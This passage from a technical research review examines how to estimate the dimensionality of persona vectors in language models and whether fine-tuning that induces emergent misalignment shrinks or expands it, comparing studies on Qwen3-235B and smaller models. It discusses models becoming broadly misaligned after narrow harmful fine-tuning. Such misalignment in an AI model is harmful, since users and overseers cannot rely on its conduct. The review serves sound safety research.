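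These results give good reason to use the correction on activations, although the Llama test is less conclusive than the test on artificial data. Nobody knows the true dimensionality of the Llama activations, so the test mainly shows that the corrected estimate stays stable as sentences are added. The same is true of the tests on recordings from mouse, macaque and human brains. Chun and colleagues also tested sentences in a single pretrained model, not personas before and after fine-tuning. Near-copies and deliberately varied lists would be more of a problem with personas.

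### Subsampling curves and extrapolation

Researchers often compute PR on random subsets of personas of increasing size and treat the final value as reliable if the curve levels off. This check needs no special estimator, but under the scaling law the curve levels off slowly. PR reaches 90% of D when N is nine times D, and 95% when N is 19 times D. For a D of 50, that means 450 and 950 personas.

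A curve can also look nearly flat while it is still too low. With a D of 50, going from 500 to 1,000 personas raises PR only from 45.5 to 47.6. Plotting 1/PR against 1/N makes the remaining bias easier to see, because the points should fall on a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 1/D. In this example, extending the line through the two points to the axis gives 2/47.6 − 1/45.5 = 0.020, or 1/50. Outliers make the line steeper but don't change where it meets the axis.

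If a paper reports only PR and N, readers can estimate D as 1 / (1/PR − 1/N). For example, a PR of 40 from 200 personas gives an estimated D of 50. This estimate assumes vectors of similar length and becomes unreliable when PR is close to N.

Neuroscientists have tested extrapolation over a much wider range. In *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026) estimated the PR of 10,000 neurons in the mouse cortex from recordings of a few hundred. They measured the spread of the neurons' variances and the mean and spread of their covariances, and assumed these would stay the same in a larger sample. They checked the method on imaging data with up to 10,000 neurons by extrapolating from random sets of 275. On average, the true PR was within one standard deviation of the prediction.

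But that standard deviation was typically 28% of the true value. An error this large would still allow a D of 50 to be distinguished from a D of 500, but it would be too large for detecting a 20% loss. The errors for two versions of one model would probably partly cancel if both used the same personas. Dahmen and colleagues also simulated networks with strong and weak internal connections and found that PR grew similarly in both at first, but differently as the number of neurons increased. Short persona lists can likewise obscure differences in D. With 20 personas, D values of 50 and 200 give PRs of 14.3 and 18.2, while 1,000 personas give 47.6 and 166.7.

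Extrapolation and the correction both estimate what would happen with more personas of the same kind. If a list contains only occupations, neither can predict the effect of adding ghosts and oracles.

### Effective rank and the Vendi score

A limited list also lowers effective rank, but not by the same amount as PR. If personas vary equally along 50 directions, a list of 200 gives an effective rank of about 44 and a PR of 40, instead of 50 for both. Effective rank is underestimated much more when there are many small directions. Suppose half the variance lies along one direction and the other half is spread evenly over 2,500 others. The true effective rank is 100 and the true PR is 4. A list of 100 personas can vary along at most 99 directions, so its effective rank is only about 20, but its PR is just under 4. Effective rank is sensitive to rare personas because it counts these small directions,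 which a short list can't measure well.

Effective rank is also harder to correct than PR. *Estimating the Spectral Moments of the Kernel Integral Operator* (2024) estimates the sum obtained by raising each eigenvalue to any chosen whole power. PR depends only on the sums of first and second powers, and the sum of third powers would give the count of order 3. The entropy in effective rank involves logarithms, so no finite set of these sums gives it exactly.

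Research on the Vendi score shows a similar contrast between the standard score, which corresponds to effective rank, and the order-2 score, which corresponds to PR. *The Vendi Score* notes that, on average, the entropy computed from a sample is no higher than the true entropy, and that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. This rate alone is not enough to determine how many samples are needed.

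*Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* tested whether the score levels off as the sample grows, using ImageNet photographs converted into vectors of 768 numbers. The standard score had almost levelled off at 5,000 images with cosine similarity, but was still growing considerably at 20,000 with a Gaussian similarity function. The order-2 score nearly reached its limit with fewer than 10,000 images for both functions. The same difference between cosine and Gaussian similarity appeared with faces, videos and GPT-4's paragraphs about countries.

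The paper also proves that the order-2 score converges for every similarity function, whereas its guarantee for the standard score requires a number of samples that grows with the number of dimensions. The order-2 guarantee is too loose to be useful for typical persona lists. With 1,000 samples, it ensures that the estimate of 1/√PR is within 0.34 of the true value with 95% probability. For a PR of 50, 1/√PR is 0.14, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any higher PR. The scaling law predicts a bias of about 0.0035, although the guarantee also has to cover unlucky samples.

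*Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* proposes a truncated version of the standard score that keeps only the t largest eigenvalues and divides the remaining share equally among them. The number of samples needed then grows with t instead of the number of dimensions. With t = 2, the spectrum 10, 1, 1, 1 becomes shares of 11/13 and 2/13, and the effective rank falls from 2.21 to 1.54. Leaving out the smaller directions makes the score easier to estimate but a poor choice for detecting the loss of rare personas.

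## Noise, error bars and controls

Correcting for a short list of personas assumes that each persona vector is exact, but vectors averaged over a model's answers contain sampling noise. This noise usually raises the participation ratio (PR), which a short list lowers.

### How noise raises the participation ratio

Suppose the personas differ along ten directions with a variance of 1 each, so the true PR is 10. Each vector has 4,096 coordinates, and in every coordinate single answers vary around the persona's long-run average with a variance of 1. Averaging over 100 answers reduces this variance to 0.01. That seems negligible beside the real differences, but over 4,096 coordinates it adds up to 41, four times the real variance. Ten eigenvalues are now 1.01 and the other 4,086 are 0.01. With unlimited personas,

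PR = (10 × 1.01 + 4,086 × 0.01)² / (10 × 1.01² + 4,086 × 0.01²) = 50.96² / 10.61 ≈ 245

More answers per persona reduce the error, but slowly.

| Answers averaged per persona | Noise variance per coordinate | PR (true value 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 3,325 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 245 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 19.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 10.8 |

Lu and colleagues collected 1,200 answers per role, which would still give a PR of 18 in this example.

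Fine-tuning can change how variable a model's answers are, so the error can differ before and after fine-tuning, which makes it a bigger problem than a constant error. The next table uses 100 answers per persona.

| Change after fine-tuning | Real directions | Noise variance per coordinate | PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.01 | 245 |
| Answers become twice as variable | 10 | 0.02 | 702 |
| Half of the real directions disappear | 5 | 0.01 | 383 |
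| Both | 5 | 0.02 | 1,105 |

A model can look more diverse because its answers have become more erratic. This is a realistic concern, since Costa and Vicente found that answers given in character were less repeatable after harmful fine-tuning. Even when noise is constant, losing real directions of variation can raise the participation ratio (PR), because the remaining variance is spread more evenly.

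Noise can also differ a lot between models that seem comparable. *Through the Looking Glass* measured how much a token's representation varied with context in eight small models that differed only in their random starting weights and training data order. This variance differed by a factor of 700 between models and was higher in better models, so the bias was largest in the models for which a researcher might most want to report high dimensionality.

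Noise lowers PR if it is concentrated along a few directions, so a noisy measurement is not always too high. If all 41 units of noise variance lay along a single separate direction, PR would fall from 10 to 1.5. Random differences in answer length might have this effect if they mainly changed one very large coordinate.

### Splitting the answers into halves

Researchers can remove much of this bias by splitting each persona's answers at random into two halves and averaging each half separately. Call the two averages x and y. Both contain the persona's true vector, but their noise is independent. The squared length of x is too large on average because it includes the squared length of the noise. The inner product of x and y does not have this excess on average, because independent errors are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign.

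*The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) applies a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904 to the problem of choosing business metrics from customer experiments. It splits each experiment's customers into two halves and compares an effect measured in one half with an effect measured in the other. Since no customer is in both halves, the errors are independent by design and there is no shared error to subtract afterwards.

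For PR, Chun and colleagues combine products across two repeated measurements with their correction for sample size. A version suited to persona vectors starts from the formula for four distinct personas i, j, k and l. Let u = xᵢ − xⱼ and v = xₖ − xₗ be differences from the first half of the answers, and let u′ and v′ be the same differences from the second half. Then

corrected PR = (mean of (u·u′)(v·v′)) / (mean of (u·v)(u′·v′))

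with both averages taken over every choice of four distinct personas. In the numerator, each inner product compares a difference with its own repetition, so the noise averages out. In the denominator, each inner product stays within one half but involves two unrelated pairs of personas. Multiplying the results from the two halves then gives the square of the true inner product on average.

Both corrections are necessary. The table shows roughly what each method would give in the example with ten real directions, 1,000 personas and 100 answers per persona.

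| Method | PR (true value 10) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 196 |
| Correction for the number of personas only | 245 |
| Split halves only | 7 |
| Both corrections | 10 |

Correcting only for the number of personas makes the result worse, because it removes a downward bias that had partly offset the effect of noise. The split-halves row follows *Through the Looking Glass*, which computes a covariance matrix between the two halves and takes its PR. With a limited number of personas, that matrix still contains random errors, which are as often negative as positive. PR squares these errors, so they add up in the denominator instead of cancelling out.

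In *Through the Looking Glass*, splitting the data changed PR by less than one unit in every model, while PR itself ranged from about 30 to 107. Noise was therefore a minor problem, even though its size varied. It might be equally minor in some persona studies, and splitting their data would test this without collecting new answers.

The estimate also depends on how the halves enter the formula. In Chun and colleagues' printed version, the main term of the denominator multiplies one persona's first half by another's second half and squares the result. Each half then appears twice, so its noise no longer averages out if errors in different coordinates are correlated. Their proof does not cover this term, because it deals only with products of four different personas. One odd answer probably shifts many activations together, which would correlate their errors, so the arrangement with u and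 v is safer. Even with uncorrelated errors, the printed version would give 8.3 in the example instead of 10 if it used every coordinate.

Splitting cannot remove an error that both halves share. Chun and colleagues give examples from brain recordings, such as slow drift in the signal. In a language model, the shared error might come from the wording of a persona's description. If the description of the jester happens to mention cards, both halves of his answers may mention them too, and the formula will count this as part of the persona. Averaging over more repetitions can't reduce an error that is identical in every repetition, because every product contains it in full, although Chun and colleagues claim that averaging reduces shared noise in proportion to the number of repetitions.

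Researchers have to decide what counts as noise before they split the answers. A character's particular reactions to the questions count as real if both halves contain the same questions, and as noise if each half contains different ones. Using different system prompts in each half as well would remove the effect of their wording, but it would leave some answers unused. For example, Lu and colleagues used 240 questions and five prompts. One half could use 120 questions with two of the prompts, and the other could use the remaining questions with the other three, but this would leave out 600 of the 1,200 answers.

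The corrected estimate also varies more from sample to sample, and in a small study its denominator can be close to zero or negative. *The Noise Is the Signal* treats its ratio as undefined unless both variances it estimates across halves are positive, and reports that all 69 candidate metrics met this condition. A similar check would be sensible for PR. Averaging the numerators and denominators over many random splits at least makes the result depend less on any single split.

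Vectors recorded at the end of a prompt don't need this correction, but they still depend on the wording of the description. A researcher could write two paraphrases of every description and treat them as the two halves.

Noise also affects estimates of local dimension. In a simulation by Chun and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour estimator TwoNN substantially overestimated the true dimension, while a corrected participation ratio computed within small neighbourhoods came close. In recordings from macaque visual cortex, the corrected estimate was again much lower than TwoNN's, but the true dimension is unknown.

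### Error bars from resampling personas

An error bar should show how much PR might change with another set of personas from the same population. The bootstrap is a common way to estimate this. It draws N personas from the original N with replacement, recomputes the result and repeats many times. It works well for averages but poorly for PR, because each draw contains duplicates. A draw of 200 from 200 personas contains only about 126 different ones.

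Duplicates have the same effect as the self-comparisons that lower PR in a short list. Two places in a bootstrap draw contain the same persona with a probability of 1/N, which adds a second 1/N to the scaling law:

1/PR ≈ 2/N + 1/D

If one model's PR with unlimited personas, D, is 50, the original list of 200 personas gives a PR of 40, but the bootstrap draws average about 33.6. The whole bootstrap interval can therefore lie below the original estimate. For a second model with a D of 40, the figures are 33.3 and 28.8, so the bootstrap also shrinks the gap between the two models, from 6.7 to about 4.8. Total variance is much less affected, because duplicate personas in the draws lower it by only 1/N, or 0.5% for 200 personas.

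Drawing a subset of the personas without replacement avoids duplicates. Costa and Vicente, for instance, repeatedly drew 80% of their personas. But any two of these subsets share most of their personas, so they resemble each other too closely. The resulting band is only about half as wide as the uncertainty from drawing a fresh set of personas.

The factor of one half is easiest to derive for an average. Suppose each persona has a value with variance σ². The average over a fresh set of N personas then has a variance of σ²/N. If researchers instead keep the same N personas and repeatedly average m of them, the results vary around the full average with a variance of

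σ²/m − σ²/N = (σ²/N) × (N − m)/m

With m equal to 80% of N, the last factor is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. The variance is a quarter of the value that researchers want, so the standard deviation is half of it. A standard method called the delete-d jackknife corrects for this by multiplying the variance by m/(N − m), which is 4 in this case. (The d stands for the number of personas left out, not the length of the vectors.)

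Doubling the width is a reasonable approximation even though PR isn't an average, because each persona in a long list usually changes PR only slightly, and these small changes nearly add up. Researchers should centre the wider band on the estimate from the full list, because the smaller draws have a slightly lower PR. With a D of 50, for example, 1,000 personas give 47.6 and 800 give 47.1. Drawing half of the personas would give a band of the right width without any adjustment, but would lower PR to 45.5.

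Comparing two models requires an error bar for the difference between them. If both models use the same personas in every draw, a persona that raises PR in one model will often raise it in the other, and much of that variation cancels in the difference. Suppose the original model's PR ranges from 45 to 50 across draws and the fine-tuned model's from 43 to 48. The ranges overlap, but the fine-tuned model's PR could still be 2 lower in every draw. Separate error bars would hide this, so the error bar should be calculated from the differences within each draw.

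### Variation between training runs

None of these intervals covers the randomness of fine-tuning itself. A training run depends on its seed, a number that determines random choices such as the order of the examples. A second run on the same data with a different seed produces a somewhat different model, and adding personas doesn't measure how different. If a study compares one harmful run with one benign run, even a narrow interval shows only that these two models differ.

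Results can differ greatly between training runs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 12 openly available models, with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, using several seeds for each. Only two became broadly misaligned consistently across seeds. A single run of one of the others could have produced broad misalignment or not, and any change in that model's personas might be equally hard to reproduce.

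There is less evidence about how PR itself varies between seeds. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the five models that trained successfully had early-layer PRs between 98.4 and 106.7, with a standard deviation of about 3% of the mean. Three others failed to train properly and had PRs between 30 and 46. These models were pretrained with different seeds, so fine-tuned copies of a single model will probably differ less. Still, if fine-tuning runs varied as much as the five successful models, a 4% difference between two runs would not be unusual.

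Three runs per condition are common. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), for example, repeats its fine-tuning experiments with three seeds and reports the mean. Three runs are much better than one, but they give a poor estimate of the spread. A standard 95% interval for the mean extends 2.5 standard deviations either side with three runs, compared with 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. Individual results are worth publishing alongside the mean, especially if some runs become misaligned and others don't.

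Results may also depend on when training stops. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that broad misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a model's representations changed back and forth during training, both when the model was becoming more aligned and when it was becoming less aligned. A measurement at the final checkpoint alone may therefore reflect a temporary high or low. Measuring PR at several checkpoints would show whether a change lasts.

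### What the benign control isolates

A benign control measures how much fine-tuning on harmless data changes PR. If PR is 40 in the original model, 36 in the benign control and 33 after harmful training, harmful training lowers PR by 17.5%, but harmless training also lowers it by 10%. Only the remaining 7.5 percentage points could be due to the harmful content.

This subtraction isolates the effect of harmful content only to the extent that the two datasets match in other respects. *An Emergent Mirage* found that the effects of fine-tuning were highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. A control with shorter answers or a different topic could therefore produce a different PR for reasons unrelated to harm. Costa and Vicente had well-matched pairs for code and for medical advice, with 7,049 examples in each of the two medical datasets. Their datasets of risky financial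 advice and extreme sports had no harmless counterparts, so their results are harder to attribute to harmful content in those two cases.

Fine-tuning on bad advice may change a model's weights more than fine-tuning on closely matched good advice with the same recipe, because a model trained as a helpful assistant presumably assigns bad advice a lower probability. An extra drop in PR could then reflect the size of the weight change rather than the harmfulness of the advice. A second control with strange but harmless answers would help to separate these explanations.

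### Checking for general damage

Fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that its PR has little to do with personas. Incoherent answers add noise and may raise PR, while answering everything with the same kind of code may lower it. Costa and Vicente had GPT-4o rate the coherence of answers given without a persona on a scale from 0 to 100. When they fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, its score fell from 96.0 to 28.1 with secure code, the benign control, and to 7.4 with insecure code. Both versions answered most questions with code. Costa and Vicente excluded the model because the control was affected almost as strongly as the insecure version.

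On the same check, the coherence of Qwen3-235B, the model used for the activation measurements, fell from 98.8 to 45.6 after training on secure code and to 51.2 after training on insecure code. The secure-code version, which is the benign control, was slightly less coherent than the harmful version, so incoherence alone is unlikely to explain a greater loss of dimensions in the harmful version. But training heavily damaged both versions, and gentler training might produce a different result.

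A single test of general ability can miss a loss of coherence. On a set of 228 multiple-choice knowledge questions, the insecure version of Qwen3-235B scored about 2 percentage points below the original, a difference that could be due to chance. It could evidently still pick the right letter even though its longer answers had become incoherent. A study of personas should therefore test coherence in answers of the same kind and length as those it uses for the vectors.

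Before computing PR, researchers should also decide which models are too damaged to include. If they decide afterwards, it is tempting to find fault only with the models that give inconvenient results. *Through the Looking Glass* made this decision in advance by separating successful from failed training runs on quality alone.

### Testing many layers

If fine-tuning had no effect, testing each of the 94 layers of Qwen3-235B at the 5% significance level would still produce 4.7 false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be over 99%.

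The tests aren't independent, because each layer adds to the residual stream it receives from the previous one. A chance difference in one layer therefore tends to persist in the next few, and ten neighbouring layers that all show a drop may provide little more evidence than one. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests, would require a p-value below 0.0005 at each layer. The correction is valid but too strict when the layers are so similar.

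A permutation test takes the similarity into account. Suppose researchers have five harmful and five benign training runs. They find the layer where the two groups' average PR differs most and record that difference. Then they reassign the labels "harmful" and "benign" in every possible way and repeat the search each time. If the real labels give a larger difference than nearly all the others, chance is an unlikely explanation, however many layers the researchers searched.

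This permutation test also shows how many training runs a study needs. With three runs per group, there are only 20 ways to assign the group labels. Swapping the two labels gives the same absolute difference, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 10%. Four runs per group give 70 assignments and a minimum p-value of 2.9%, and five give 252 assignments and a minimum of 0.8%. With one run per group, the test cannot detect a difference.

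Researchers with only one run per group can still widen the error bars so that, in 95% of persona draws, the results at all layers fall inside the band at once. This would account for the search across layers, but not for differences between training runs. They can also avoid the search by choosing one layer or range of layers in advance, or by averaging the change over all layers, though an average over 94 layers would dilute a drop confined to the last few.

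## What the activation studies have found

Two groups have counted the dimensions of persona vectors before and after the kind of fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment. Costa and Vicente found fewer dimensions after fine-tuning in one large model, but a preliminary project from 2026 found more in several smaller ones. The groups took their vectors from different parts of the conversation and from models trained in different ways, so both results could be correct.

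### A drop in Qwen3-235B

Costa and Vicente compared three versions of Qwen3-235B: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code, and a control fine-tuned on secure code. They gave every version the same 1,000 persona prompts, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, centred the vectors and computed the participation ratio (PR) at all 94 layers.

At the final layer, the insecure version's PR was 10.5% below the original's. The PR of the control, which was fine-tuned on harmless code, also fell by about 3.5%, a third as much, leaving a gap of about 7.0 percentage points between the two fine-tuned versions. Averaged over all 94 layers, the gap was only 0.52 points. The effect was small and uneven across most layers and clearer in the last few.

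A 10.5% drop in PR is a small change in how the personas relate to each other. If the vectors have equal length, the typical cosine between personas grew by about 6%. For example, if the original PR was 50, the cosine rose from 0.141 to 0.149. No user would notice a change that small between two particular personas.

*Intrinsic Guardrails*, by Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, maps personality traits inside language models, including the Big Five, the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and tendencies such as sycophancy. It reports that the arrangement of these traits is highly stable between aligned models and their misaligned fine-tuned versions. This finding is compatible with a 10% lower PR, because a change that small can leave the arrangement looking almost the same.

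An earlier version of the paper relied on questionnaire answers from four models, one of them DeepSeek-V3.1, and contained no evidence about dimensions. By the third version, Costa and Vicente had added the PR analysis of the activations, replaced DeepSeek-V3.1 with Qwen3.5 in the main comparison and explained the exclusion in an appendix. They had therefore proposed persona-model collapse before they reported any test of it in the activations, which is a modest point in the hypothesis's favour.

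### How far the drop can be trusted

Costa and Vicente fine-tuned only one model per condition, so their intervals don't cover differences between training runs, as they acknowledge. If such runs varied by about 3%, as the successful small models in *Through the Looking Glass* did, two runs of the same recipe would differ by 7 points or more roughly one time in ten. The true variation is probably smaller, but searching 94 layers makes a large chance difference in at least one of them more likely.

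The intervals come from 60 random draws of 800 personas, with the same personas for all three versions in each draw. As the previous section explained, such intervals need to be about twice as wide to represent a fresh set of personas. Their endpoints are also imprecise, because the 2.5th percentile of 60 values lies between the lowest and the second-lowest, so one or two unusual draws determine it. This is a minor problem that more draws would easily fix.

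The low coherence of the fine-tuned models is a bigger concern. Costa and Vicente trained them with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. They went through the data once, in batches of four examples, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which sets how far each batch moves the weights. This training roughly halved coherence, from 98.8 to 51.2 for the model trained on insecure code and to 45.6 for the one trained on secure code. Each of the lower scores has a standard error of nearly 3, so the two do not clearly differ.

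Such damage makes it hard to generalise from the gap between them. A model that has lost half its coherence may process persona descriptions differently from a gently fine-tuned one, and the harmful content might matter only when the model is also damaged.

GPT-4o would have been a better model to examine, because training on insecure code made its answers in character much less repeatable while its coherence fell only from 99.5 to 95.8. But OpenAI doesn't release its weights, so outside researchers can't record its activations. The main comparison includes two model families with open weights, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Qwen3 became incoherent after training on either secure or insecure code. Qwen3.5 kept a coherence of 76.7 with secure code but fell to 42.5 with insecure code, so researchers comparing its persona vectors couldn't separate harm from incoherence.

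Even if the drop is real, a change concentrated in the last few layers may reflect only how replies begin. Costa and Vicente describe the effect as strongest near the readout. Fine-tuning on insecure code could make those openings more alike than fine-tuning on secure code does, without making the model worse at distinguishing roles such as judge and jester.

### A rise in several smaller models

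The preliminary project reached the opposite result. It covered several model families, including Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and used versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to study emergent misalignment. For each family, it compared 48 to 200 roles that the original and fine-tuned models shared. Each persona vector was the average of the activations for answers written in character, much like those of Lu and colleagues.

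PR, effective rank and intrinsic dimension all rose in every fine-tuned model, and also in two controls that had not become misaligned. One control stayed coherent, while the other produced incoherent answers because its prompt format didn't match its training. The text gives the direction of these changes but not their size, so it can't be used to compare the size of the rise with that of the drop in Qwen3-235B.

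Most of the movement in the persona vectors was a single shift shared by all roles, and no role moved in the opposite direction. The coherent control shifted too, so the shift is a general feature of narrow fine-tuning, not a sign of misalignment. If the project centred each model's vectors on their own mean, this shift can't affect PR, and the rise in PR must come from the smaller movements that remain after subtracting it.

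If the study didn't centre the activations, the shift could have raised the participation ratio (PR) by shortening the mean vector, which dominates uncentred PR. But intrinsic dimension, which doesn't depend on the mean, rose as well, so a lack of centring is unlikely to explain the whole rise in PR.

One direction accounted for 17–54% of the movement left after subtracting the shift, compared with the 1–3% that evenly spread noise would produce. Some of the persona-specific change is therefore structured, but it may not be meaningful, because real sampling noise isn't evenly spread either.

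The project describes the result as an expansion of the model's cast of characters. The counts don't establish this, because PR doesn't measure how far apart the personas are. The project's plots show each model's personas along the original model's leading directions, and some sets of personas expand while others contract. A set that contracts along its largest direction can easily gain PR.

A modest drop in the largest eigenvalue could raise PR even as total variance falls. In the plot for Gemma-3-12B, the leading components carry 85% of the variance. If there are three of them, PR can't be higher than 4.2. Hypothetical eigenvalues of 60, 15 and 10, followed by fifteen of 1 each, would give a PR of 2.54. If fine-tuning reduced the largest from 60 to 50, total variance would fall by 10% and PR would rise by 12%, to 2.85.

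Other results from the project fit the persona selection model better than either an expansion or a collapse. In every family, misalignment was more common in the fine-tuned models whose default assistant had moved further away from the assistant end of the range than the other roles had. The ranking was stable when recomputed on random halves of the role list. Subtracting the common shift from the activations reduced misalignment in the Qwen models, but not in Llama. If that result holds up, PR excludes by design some of the change that matters most for behaviour.

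The paper calls its findings suggestive and gives several reasons for caution. Each family had only three to five fine-tuned models, and only the Qwen family had enough for a meaningful statistical test. None of the correlations tested between geometric measures and the rate of misalignment remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Asking a model to play a role also changes the context in which it answers, which may affect the original and fine-tuned models differently.

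### Why the results might differ

The studies differ in almost every design choice that earlier sections identified as important.

| | Costa and Vicente | Project on smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-235B | Several families, including models of 8 to 14 billion parameters |
| Personas | 1,000 descriptions | 48–200 roles per family |
| Source of the vectors | Last token of the prompt | Average over answers in character |
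| Layers | All 94, with the clearest drop in the last few | All layers, with the main analysis of role movements at 70% of the depth |
| Training | LoRA on code | Mostly LoRA, on various datasets; full fine-tuning for Gemma |
| Change from the original model | Lower at the final layer | Higher, including in controls |

Some of the disagreement may come from the comparison each study emphasises. Costa and Vicente focus on the gap between harmful and harmless training, whereas the project compares fine-tuned models with the originals. A model can have a higher PR than the original and still have a lower one than the control. If PR is 40 in the original, 46 in the control and 44 after harmful training, the harmful training raised PR by 10%, compared with 15% for the control. The choice of comparison can't explain the disagreement at the final layer of Qwen3-235B, where the insecure version's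 PR also fell below the original's.

Layer 66 is about 70 per cent of the way through Qwen3-235B, and the gap between the two fine-tuned versions was probably small there. The studies therefore conflict most if PR also rose in the last few layers of the smaller models. If it rose only in the middle layers, the studies may have measured different stages of processing. A model could form its representations of characters much as it did before fine-tuning and then convert them into a narrower set of opening words.

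The disagreement seems most likely to come from whether the vectors were taken from the prompt or the response. Narrow fine-tuning changes what a model writes, and only vectors averaged over the response reflect that change. If a few roles drift into code or medical language, PR can rise even if the model interprets the role descriptions in slightly fewer ways than before. Such drift would also explain why the controls changed in the same direction.

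The vectors from Qwen3-235B contain no sampling noise, so noise can't have caused the drop, but it could have caused the rise in the smaller models. Noise spread over thousands of directions multiplies PR by roughly (1 + r)², where r is the ratio of noise variance to real variance. If r grew from 5% to 10% after fine-tuning, PR would rise by about 10% even if the characters didn't change. Noise also tends to raise effective rank and intrinsic dimension, so it would account for all three increases. This explanation is less convincing for the coherent control, whose answers had no obvious reason to become more erratic.

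**The number of personas** is the weakest of these explanations. A short list makes differences look smaller but doesn't reverse them, and both studies used the same personas before and after fine-tuning. Correcting for the limit of 1,000 personas would slightly increase the drop in Qwen3-235B, to 11.0% if the original PR was 50 and 14.4% if it was 300.

The kind of persona could matter more. The project's roles included the default assistant, which moved more than the others and may have been far from most of them. If it moved towards them, the variance along one large direction would shrink and PR would rise. Costa and Vicente's descriptions, such as the guide to Himalayan flora, don't include the assistant. If fine-tuning mainly reduces the difference between the assistant and other personas, PR could rise for a list with the assistant and many fantastical roles but fall for a list of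 ordinary people.

Neither study can separate the effects of model size and training recipe from those of other factors. Qwen3-235B has at least 16 times as many parameters as the three smaller models named above, but it also received a different treatment that did a lot of damage. Damage alone doesn't always lower PR, since the project's incoherent control gained dimensions. However, that comparison is between response vectors and prompt vectors, and incoherent answers would be expected to add noise to the response vectors.

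### Which data could decide

The smaller models would be the easiest to test, because their fine-tuned versions already exist. A researcher could give them the 1,000 persona prompts from Costa and Vicente, whose list and analysis code are public, and record the activations at the last token of each prompt. If PR fell under this method but rose in answers from the same models, then most of the disagreement would come from whether a study measures prompts or responses. If PR rose under both methods, the disagreement would have to come from the model or the training.

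The project also extracted persona vectors at every layer, so the final layers can be checked without running the models again. Recomputing PR without the default assistant would take a few minutes. Testing for noise would require individual answers, either existing or newly generated, to split into halves as the previous section described. In the Qwen3-235B data, the natural check is whether each kind of training raised or lowered PR in the middle layers relative to the original model. If PR rose in both trained versions, the result would match the smaller models, and only the last few layers would remain in dispute.

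Some checks need new training runs. Costa and Vicente did not release their fine-tuned models, so nobody else can collect in-character answers from the same weights. Existing data also can't isolate the effect of model size, because no one has applied the same recipe to small and large models and measured persona vectors in both. The data also don't show how much PR varies between runs with different seeds. That variation is the first thing to measure, because one more pair of runs could make the 7-point gap in Qwen3-235B disappear.

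The medical-advice models in the same paper would be a good place to start. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 on matched sets of good and bad medical advice, in batches of 16 and at a learning rate 20 times lower than for code. They report questionnaire results for these models but no PR. Measuring PR would show whether the drop also appears with gentler training and a harmful dataset that contains no code. If it did, there would be much less reason to suspect that the drop reflects code-like opening words.

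Even a drop that recurred in every run wouldn't show that losing dimensions contributes to misalignment. To test this, Costa and Vicente propose training a model on harmful data while rewarding it for keeping its original in-character answers to the questionnaire. If the model still became misaligned but its persona vectors stayed as varied as before, the Assistant's character would have changed without any collapse. They would test the model on personas and questions left out of training, because it could simply memorise the answers to those it was trained on.

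### Effective rank across post-training stages

There is more research on how post-training changes the dimensionality of activations on general text. These studies use ordinary passages that differ in topic, style and format, so they don't measure personas, but they show whether fine-tuning usually raises or lowers dimensionality.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, computed effective rank from the last layer's activations at the last token of web passages. To study post-training, they used the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.1 models, which are based on Llama and have public versions from each stage. Effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, and during direct preference optimisation, where it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during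 reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether each answer is correct. They link the fall to less varied output.

Fine-tuning on insecure code is also supervised, so on this pattern PR should have risen in Qwen3-235B. It fell after both kinds of code, although Costa and Vicente used the same layer and token position. One possible reason is that Tülu's supervised training covers a broad range of instructions, while a dataset of only code is narrow. Another is that effective rank gives more weight than PR to directions with little variance, so one measure can rise while the other falls. A model may also represent web text in more ways while representing characters in fewer. The rise in the smaller models fits the pattern, but this may be a coincidence because their vectors come from answers.

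Li and colleagues also give a reason for caution about PR, which is dominated by the largest directions. When they removed the ten largest directions from the activations of a pretrained model, OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 15.5%. The information needed to answer the questions was almost entirely in the smaller directions. If the same is true of personas, PR could fall without affecting the model's ability to play them, or stay the same despite a serious loss of that ability. Nobody seems to have tested this by removing the largest persona directions and checking whether the model can still play the roles.

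The direction of change can also depend on the model. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compared eight pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, measuring PR in the part of the activations most closely tied to predicting the next token. PR ranged from 2.89 to 7.21 in the pretrained models and from 3.60 to 5.00 in the tuned ones, with no systematic shift up or down. The model that started at 7.21 must have lost at least 30%, and the one that started at 2.89 must have gained at least 24%. Some of this convergence may be chance, since extreme values tend to be less extreme when measured again. Even so, the opposite results from Qwen3-235B and a few smaller models are less surprising if instruction tuning alone can move PR this far in both directions.

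By contrast, *GRRR* (2026) examined the weights themselves. Across 29 training stages, including supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, it found that the singular values of the weight matrices hardly changed, even when the models behaved differently afterwards. The matrices' effective rank was therefore almost constant. In one case, the update to the weights had a stable rank of 382 (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest), but only 1.3% of that carried over to the model's own stable rank.

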